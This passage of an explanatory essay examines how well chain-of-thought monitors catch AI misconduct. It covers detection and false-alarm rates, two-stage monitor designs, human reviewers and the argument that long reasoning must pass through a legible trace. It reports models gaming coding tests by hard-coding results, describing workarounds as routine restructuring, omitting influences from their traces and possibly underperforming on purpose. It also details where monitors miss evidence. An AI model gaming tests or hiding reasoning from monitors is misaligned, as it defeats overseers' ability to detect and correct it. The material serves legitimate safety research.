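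On the logic puzzles, useful traces made the monitor's flags more reliable but didn't help it find more errors. Clear writing may therefore prevent false alarms without preventing misses. On graduate-level science, the relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for trace length. They suspect a competence barrier. A monitor can check a calculation from the trace alone, but it needs knowledge of chemistry to check a claim about chemistry.

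These monitors had 1 to 7 billion parameters, and each correlation was calculated from about a dozen models, so the figures are weak evidence about the monitors that large companies use. The barrier probably exists for larger monitors too, but at a higher level of difficulty.

### More thinking and better instructions

A developer can also get more out of the monitor it already has by letting it think for longer. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper on OpenAI's December 2025 test suite, Guan, Wang and colleagues gave a weak monitor more time to think about a strong agent. Its score improved with extra thinking, and improved faster when it could see the trace. This makes sense if the trace contains evidence that takes effort to interpret. When the monitor sees only actions, there may be less for it to work out. Extra thinking also usually helped on Martin and Roger's long transcripts.

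Instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested monitors that read a trace step by step and look for the first error. Their prompt listed nine types of error, such as calculation errors, overlooked conditions and endless loops. They measured how often monitors located the first error in 450 flawed traces, and how often they flagged errors in 193 sound solutions to mathematics problems.

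| Monitor | First errors located | Sound traces flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with a prompt for checking facts | 36% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, trained to score steps | 68% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without the list | 63% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with the list | 87% | 1.0% |

The fact-checking prompt made GPT-4o flag most of the sound solutions. With the prompt that contained the list, GPT-4o located 69% of the errors instead of 36%. This 33-point difference is larger than the 18-point difference between GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash when both had the list. A small model trained for the job was also slightly better at locating errors than Gemini was without the list.

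The list helped Gemini mainly with unusual errors. It raised the share of loops that Gemini located from 2% to 94%, but the share of overlooked conditions only from 40% to 42%. The test contained 50 traces for each type of error, many of them from deliberately misled models. Loops, digressions and premature conclusions together made up less than 2% of the natural errors in one set of olympiad-level problems. If we weight Wang and colleagues' results by how often each type occurred in that set, the list raises the share of errors that Gemini locates from about 85% to about 88%.

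The researchers also used the same nine types to label the test. A company that lists known kinds of misconduct can expect a similar benefit for those kinds, but the list may not help with kinds nobody has thought of.

The low false-alarm rate for Gemini 3 Flash is based on two flags in 193 traces, so the true rate could be almost 4%. The problems were also much easier than the physics questions, on which the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 18% of sound traces. A false-alarm rate measured on easy problems can't be assumed to hold on hard ones, even for models from the same family.

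### A small monitor in front of a large one

To save money, a company can have a small monitor read everything and forward only suspicious traces to a large one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) attributes the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a fast test rejected most candidates. The first stage can also be a probe that reads a model's activations, or a set of fixed rules. In *StepShield*, fixed rules settled 74% of an agent's steps, and the rest went to a language model that cost $0.0003 per step. Monitoring a million steps would then cost about $77, compared with $300 if the language model checked every step.

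The saving comes at a price in misses. Suppose the small monitor forwards 60% of bad traces and the large one catches 95% of those. The system catches

0.60 × 0.95 = 57%.

Even a perfect large monitor would only raise this to 60%, because it never receives the other 40% of bad traces. The company could also send the large monitor a random 5% of the traces that the small monitor doesn't forward. With the original large monitor, this would add 0.40 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 2 percentage points, for a total of 59%. Such an audit can show that the small monitor is missing bad traces, but it catches few of them.

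Lowering the small monitor's threshold helps more. In the next table, the small monitor has a separation of 2. The large one costs 30 times as much per trace and again catches 95% of the bad traces it reads.

| Harmless traces forwarded | Bad traces forwarded | Bad traces caught in the end | Cost per trace (small monitor alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 35% | 1.3 |
| 5% | 64% | 61% | 2.5 |
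| 20% | 88% | 83% | 7 |
| 50% | 98% | 93% | 16 |
| No small monitor | – | 95% | 30 |

When the small monitor raises a false alarm, the stronger monitor only has to read one more trace, so it makes sense to accept many false alarms. But the small monitor must be able to tell bad traces from harmless ones to some degree. On the physics traces, Llama 3.3 70B had a separation of about 0.5, so to forward 60% of the flawed traces, it would have to forward about 40% of the sound ones. A two-stage system is therefore much better suited to catching openly stated cheating than to catching errors in difficult arguments.

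The large monitor also reduces the work for human reviewers. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for testing computer security, gives an example in which 5% of cases are bad. The first stage catches 90% of them and flags 30% of the harmless cases. The second stage catches 85% of the bad cases it receives and flags 10% of the harmless ones. If the two stages' errors are independent, adding the second stage raises the share of alarms that are real from 14% to 57% but lowers the detection rate from 90% to 76.5%.

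In practice the errors are often related. *Agentic Security* warns that two models from the same family tend to fail on the same inputs. The second stage then repeats many of the first stage's false alarms, so reviewers gain less. The random audit also becomes less useful, because the traces the small monitor missed are harder for the large one too. If the large monitor catches only half of them, the audit in the example adds 1 point instead of 2.

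Motivated reasoning can also persuade the small monitor not to forward a trace, even if the large monitor might have resisted the same justification. The company could have the small monitor judge the actions twice, once with the trace and once without it, and forward the case if either verdict is suspicious. Guan and colleagues suggest studying whether monitors that see different parts of a run make different mistakes, and perhaps combining them. If the reading without the trace caught a third of the bad cases that the small monitor missed when it read the trace, the system in the example would catch 70% instead of 57%, though it would also forward more harmless cases. In Baker's training run, a second reading would have caught almost nothing new, because the monitor that saw only actions caught hardly any tricks that the other one missed.

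### People reading long traces

Human experts are slow and expensive, though they might seem the strongest monitors. Yeadon's team lacked the resources to have physicists label all the traces. In the pilot study, pairs of annotators named the same step as the first error only 43% of the time and came within one step of each other 64% of the time. These figures measure agreement, so they don't show how many errors a single expert would miss.

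*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, who complained that traces were too long and repetitive. Several could not connect conclusions to their premises when the model corrected itself or went back to an earlier idea. Some looked for errors in the plan, others in the key assumptions or in passages where the model repeated itself, so two readers of the same trace may check different parts.

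Chen and colleagues built a tool that marks suspected errors and draws the connections between steps. Sixteen people tried it and rated its help in locating errors 6.25 out of 7 on average, but the study didn't measure whether they found more errors with it than without it. The program behind the tool, which uses GPT-5, found 80% of the faulty sentences in 13 traces, but only 31% of its flags were correct, so a user still has to reject about two out of three. A simpler GPT-5 prompt found 66% of the faulty sentences, and 43% of its flags were correct.

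*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors when they were shown a long list of the agent's steps and summaries. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

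People can also misjudge evidence after they have found it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants worked with AI agents on tasks that contained a hidden defect, such as faulty rules for refunds. In 35 cases, a participant produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in 5 of these they didn't realise what it meant. Their mistake is like that of a monitor that reads paragraph 137 and misunderstands it.

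Like language models, people may check the conclusion instead of the reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that readers often missed flaws in models' reasoning about moral questions when they agreed with the verdict. Neither people nor models reliably noticed when the reasoning left something out. Gemini 3 Flash with the list also had the most trouble catching errors where the reasoning overlooked a condition, so a human reviewer may not catch the omissions that an automated monitor misses.

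### Whether monitors keep pace with the models they read

A monitor that is strong enough for one generation of models may be too weak for the next. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra provides some evidence, because GPT-5.6 Sol monitored both Astra and itself. The tests came mostly from Guan's suite, whose score reflects both misses and false alarms. At most lengths, the monitor scored lower on Astra than on Sol, both when it read only the trace and when it saw everything. It scored higher on Astra when it saw only the actions.

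OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra's shorter traces, which often leave out or weaken the evidence and are sometimes empty. In several tests the gap largely closed when the researchers compared longer traces of equal length. This part of the decline comes from missing evidence, so it doesn't show that Sol was too weak.

In other cases, whether the monitor caught the behaviour depended on how the trace was worded. On the supposedly impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly wrote that it was getting around the limit. The monitor did worse on Astra even when the traces were short and equal in length. OpenAI attributes this mostly to where the monitor drew the line between acceptable and bad behaviour. A more capable monitor or clearer instructions might help.

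The monitor also made mistakes on traces by Sol, an equally capable model. In a test of whether an agent had asked for permission, it missed two cases because long traces led it to misjudge the order of events and which actions needed approval. On the impossible coding tasks, it flagged harmless traces in which Sol had tried a trick and then removed it. Matching the monitor's capability to the model's therefore doesn't prevent missed cases or false alarms.

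A developer can also improve monitoring by changing what the monitor reads. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model that thinks for longer can match a larger model that thinks briefly, and that the smaller model's misconduct is easier to detect. This approach requires more computation by the model instead of a stronger monitor. Guan and colleagues also asked models follow-up questions and gave the monitor the new reasoning, which substantially improved its score in many of their tests.

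## What the argument from long reasoning requires of the monitor

A miss matters most when a developer relies on the monitor to prevent serious harm. The main reason for thinking that a monitor can do this is the necessity argument, which has four premises:

1. Some dangerous tasks take many steps, each of which depends on earlier ones.
2. The model cannot do these tasks without writing the steps down.
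3. What it writes is legible.
4. A monitor that reads it will recognise the danger.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through the trace

Korbak and colleagues derive the argument from the structure of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through the trace, which serves as the model's working memory.

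This shows that the trace carries information the model uses, but not that anyone can understand it. For that, Korbak and colleagues rely on the observation that models learn from human text and tend to use words as people do. They combine the two points in what they call the externalized reasoning property: for sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers must use the trace as working memory, and "By default, humans can understand this chain of thought."

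They caution that the trace might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning, and they leave open whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning. They think many probably do, especially those that require planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as sabotage.

Experiments with hints support the argument. In 2025 Emmons and other Google DeepMind researchers compared simple hints, which state an answer, with complex ones, which make the model calculate it. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), Dhoot repeated the comparison with 11 models from several developers. A complex hint might tell the model to treat letters as numbers, add X and D, divide the sum by 4, and use the remainder as the answer.

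All 11 models followed simple hints without mentioning them. They chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose that answer when given no hint. With complex hints, the difference was at most 5 points, and models that followed a hint generally wrote out the calculation it required. Dhoot points out that the models may have been unable to do the calculation without writing it out, or just less inclined to follow a hint that took work.

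The argument also has some support from practice. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI thinks its trace monitoring would probably have caught its agents in the Hugging Face hacking incident if it had been running.

### Which tasks need a trace

Dhoot also measured how much each model needed its trace by comparing its accuracy at working out a hint with and without a trace. Most models needed a trace to multiply long numbers, though Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Almost all could solve short logic puzzles without one, the exceptions being gpt-oss-120b and OLMo3-32B. Dhoot concludes that the argument from long reasoning has to be made separately for each model, because the same task can require written reasoning from one model and not from another.

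The set of tasks that need a trace can also shrink quickly. The UK AI Security Institute measured how long competition mathematics problems take humans when a model without a trace solves half of them. According to OpenAI, the result was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If Astra's figure is right, Sol needs to write down its reasoning to solve a typical ten-minute problem, but Astra doesn't.

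OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) suggests that the risk of Astra escaping its monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a 2026 commentary, objects that a task can require written reasoning without requiring that any of it be incriminating. Someone plotting a revolution can keep useful notes, such as the train schedule, in a notebook that the secret police will read, as long as they leave out the plot itself.

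### What the model can leave out of a necessary trace

Bürger and colleagues make a similar distinction more precise. They ask whether the model needs the trace to reach its answer, and whether it needs the trace for the particular thing the monitor is looking for. This gives four levels of necessity, which they illustrate with a model that cheats on a coding task.

| Level | What needs the trace | The coding example |
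|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | Both the task and the cheat are simple |
| 1 | The answer | The model has to reason its way to the conclusion that the task is too hard, but can then hard-code the test results without further planning |
| 2 | Also the monitored property | Thoughts of cheating influence the work at some points, but no step is specifically about cheating |
| 3.m | At least m consecutive steps devoted to the property | The cheat is so complex that the model has to plan it over m steps |

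A step here is one pass through the network, which produces one token.

The special case in the working-days example reaches Level 1 at most. Once the assistant has understood the tests, it can write a line of code that returns 7 without discussing it first. Paragraph 137 exists because the model tends to write its plans down. Korbak and colleagues call this tendency a propensity and don't consider it generally robust.

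The medical experiment described at the start tested Levels 1 and 2. Qwen3-8B chose among ten thyroid diagnoses using up to 22 attributes, such as laboratory values. Bürger and colleagues kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a trace. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers in these cases, and an entry about a query on thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. When these attributes influenced an answer, the trace almost always failed to mention them.

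The researchers also tested whether the model could have added this influence at the end, separately from the written reasoning. They took traces written without the attribute, stopped each one where the model had settled on an answer, inserted the attribute into the prompt and made the model answer at once. This reproduced only about 7% of the effect of sex and 14% of the effect of the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have worked through the trace, although the model didn't mention it there.

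The model left this reasoning out of its traces. A language model judged whether each trace used the attribute, and when the researchers checked samples of the traces in which the judge had found no such use, they agreed every time. The result counts against the premise that the model writes down the relevant steps, but it is little evidence of how well monitors detect steps that are written down. The omission may be innocent, because normal laboratory values can differ between men and women, and the model may apply the right range without saying so.

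Bürger and colleagues suggest that traces become monitorable at Level 3.m if m is large enough, because a model that has to plan a cheat over thousands of tokens is much less able to leave the plan out of its trace. They exclude models that have learned to hide or control their reasoning, or that write illegibly. The hypothesis fits the results with complex hints, which very likely reached this level, but it has not been tested on dangerous behaviour. Their experiments used harmless attributes and models with at most 31 billion parameters.

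### Necessary traces that contain a wrong derivation

A model can also need its trace and write it legibly, yet give the monitor a derivation that doesn't support the answer. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained a small model on artificial word problems for which a program can check every step. All the training traces were valid and had no unnecessary steps. The training problems took up to 15 operations. The test had 4,096 problems at each length, including lengths beyond 15.

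| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

The trace was clearly useful on the longest problems. A model trained to answer without one got 18% of them right, barely more than the roughly 15% it would get by always answering zero.

At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. In 384 of these, the trace was well formed and its arithmetic was correct, so the error could be found only by comparing the trace with the problem. In one illustration, a marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. If a step should add the number of glands per manatee but adds the number of manatees instead, the total is still right, and a monitor that checks only the arithmetic would miss the error.

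Some of the 750 answers were probably lucky. The model gave a correct answer with a valid trace on 1,626 of the longest problems. On the other 2,470, it was right 30% of the time, about twice the rate that always answering zero would achieve.

In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the words in the first tenth of the sentences of each training trace. The resulting model wrote traces with scrambled openings but solved 60% of the longest problems, slightly more than the model trained on clean traces. Text can evidently help a model reach an answer even when a reader can't follow it as an argument for that answer.

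The model had only 124 million parameters, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating directly to leading systems. They also didn't test a monitor. But the decline occurred on problems only moderately longer than those in training, and the model had no incentive to hide anything. A developer who has checked traces on familiar tasks can't assume that traces will be as reliable on the harder tasks where the necessity argument matters most.

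### Evidence in the trace and no alarm

The monitor can still fail when the task needs long reasoning and the trace shows that reasoning legibly. The physics traces come close to this, because the questions required several steps and the errors were in the text, but nobody tested whether the models could have answered without a trace. Yeadon and colleagues found that the strongest monitor, Fable 5, missed 27% of the flawed traces when it had no reference answer. In the replayed security incident and the long coding transcripts, monitors also missed evidence in the text they were given.

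The necessity argument, based on layers and working memory, concerns only the model that writes the trace, so it does not rule out a monitor missing incriminating reasoning written there. When a task is hard enough that the model must write its reasoning down, that difficulty can also make the monitor's job harder, unless the model openly states what it intends. The argument is therefore strongest for tasks that are hard to carry out but easy to recognise as dangerous from the plan.

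### More evidence and more text

Longer reasoning gives the monitor more chances to see evidence, but also more text to search. In OpenAI's tests of Astra and Sol, monitors generally did better on longer traces, which often contained evidence that the short ones lacked. Martin and Roger found that monitors did worse on agent transcripts lengthened to hundreds of thousands of tokens, where the added text was harmless and the evidence stayed the same.

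These results are compatible. Detection may improve with length while the model is still adding evidence, then decline once it adds mostly unrelated work. The turning point will depend on the model, the task and the monitor.

Whether a longer trace helps the monitor depends on how often the evidence recurs. Suppose the monitor reads a trace in segments, with the separation of 3 and the 1% false-alarm rate for the whole trace used earlier. If only one segment is incriminating, lengthening the trace from 50 to 5,000 segments raises the miss rate from 71% to 95%. If one segment in every 50 is incriminating, the same lengthening lowers the miss rate from 71% to less than 1%, provided the monitor's errors are independent. About six incriminating segments in the longer trace bring the miss rate back to 71%, so the evidence can grow much more slowly than the text and still make up for the added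 length.

Extra text doesn't help the monitor if it never mentions the relevant influence. In one of OpenAI's tests, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but the reasons in its traces looked independent of that opinion. The monitor still did worse on Astra than on Sol when their traces were long and equal in length.

Bürger and colleagues' levels help predict which effect will be stronger. For the necessity argument, the length of the dangerous reasoning matters more than the length of the trace. A cheat that takes thousands of steps to plan probably leaves evidence in many places, while one that takes a single line of code may leave one incriminating passage or none, however long the rest of the task is.

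### The argument with a detection rate

Korbak and colleagues leave open how monitorable a trace has to be before a developer can rely on it. A usable version of the argument has to replace "will recognise the danger" with a number and state the conditions under which it holds. For a particular harm, model and monitor, it could run as follows:

1. In at most a share q of attempts, the model can cause the harm without written reasoning.
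2. In the remaining attempts, at least a share e of the traces contain evidence that a competent reader could recognise.
3. For traces up to a stated length, the monitor flags at least a share s of those containing such evidence, at a stated false-alarm rate.

If we assume the worst, that the monitor catches no attempt that needs no written reasoning, then

share of attempts that escape ≤ q + (1 − q) × (1 − e × s).

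The original argument is the special case in which q is 0 and both e and s are 1, so no attempts escape. Suppose instead that q is 2%, e is 95% and s is 90%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless traces up to 100,000 tokens long. Up to 16% of attempts could escape. Reducing q to zero would lower this only to 14.5%, while raising s, the monitor's detection rate, to 99% would lower it to about 8%.

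If scores follow normal curves, detecting 90% of bad traces with 0.1% false alarms requires a separation of about 4.4, compared with about 2.4 for Fable 5 on the physics traces. With a separation of 2.4, a monitor would catch only about a quarter of the bad traces at that false-alarm rate, and up to 77% of attempts could escape. These figures show how much the conclusion depends on a number that the original argument leaves out. They don't predict how a real monitoring system would perform, because openly stated misconduct may be far easier to detect than physics errors.

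Whether a 16% miss rate is acceptable depends on the harm. If a model makes ten independent attempts and the monitor has a 16% chance of missing each one, there is about an 83% chance that it misses at least one. It would almost certainly catch at least one as well, which might lead the developer to withdraw the model in time. But this helps little if a single successful attempt would be catastrophic.

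### What a safety case would have to measure

A safety case sets out the evidence and reasoning for expecting a system not to cause a catastrophe. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, proposes a two-part safety case in which the developer shows that the model lacks the dangerous capability without its trace, and that monitoring would detect dangerous reasoning in the trace. The plan includes the monitor's ability to flag such reasoning but leaves the details to other work on safety cases. Those details determine s and part of the evidence for e.

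A measurement of q can be too high or too low. The tester may overestimate what the model can do without a trace if the model writes its intermediate steps in the answer instead. The tester may underestimate it if the model deliberately underperforms, or if the model could do more with meaningless filler tokens, which give it extra computation. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified outsiders access to the raw traces and relevant details of the model's architecture, so that they can check whether the model still needs written reasoning.

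To estimate e, expert readers would have to examine traces from successful attempts at the harmful task, or at a safe substitute of similar difficulty. They should record whether the evidence recurs or appears only once. Showing that the whole task needs a trace isn't enough, because the harmful part may not need one.

The tests for s should cover each relevant range of trace lengths and include biased justifications and evidence in the middle of traces. Showing with 95% confidence that the monitor's detection rate is at least 90% takes 29 independent planted cases, all of them caught. Doing this for each combination of five length ranges and ten kinds of misconduct takes 1,450 cases. Showing a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless traces with no false alarms. Estimating misses in deployment would still require the audits described earlier.

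The monitor also has to be tested under the conditions in which it will be used. According to Schulz, monitoring during deployment has to be mostly automatic because of the volume, while people can do more of the reading in tests before release. A detection rate for human experts therefore can't support a case that relies on an automated monitor. Yeadon and colleagues caution that monitoring a model while it works can be substantially harder than results on completed traces suggest, so a developer who wants to stop an action before it happens has to measure s on unfinished traces.
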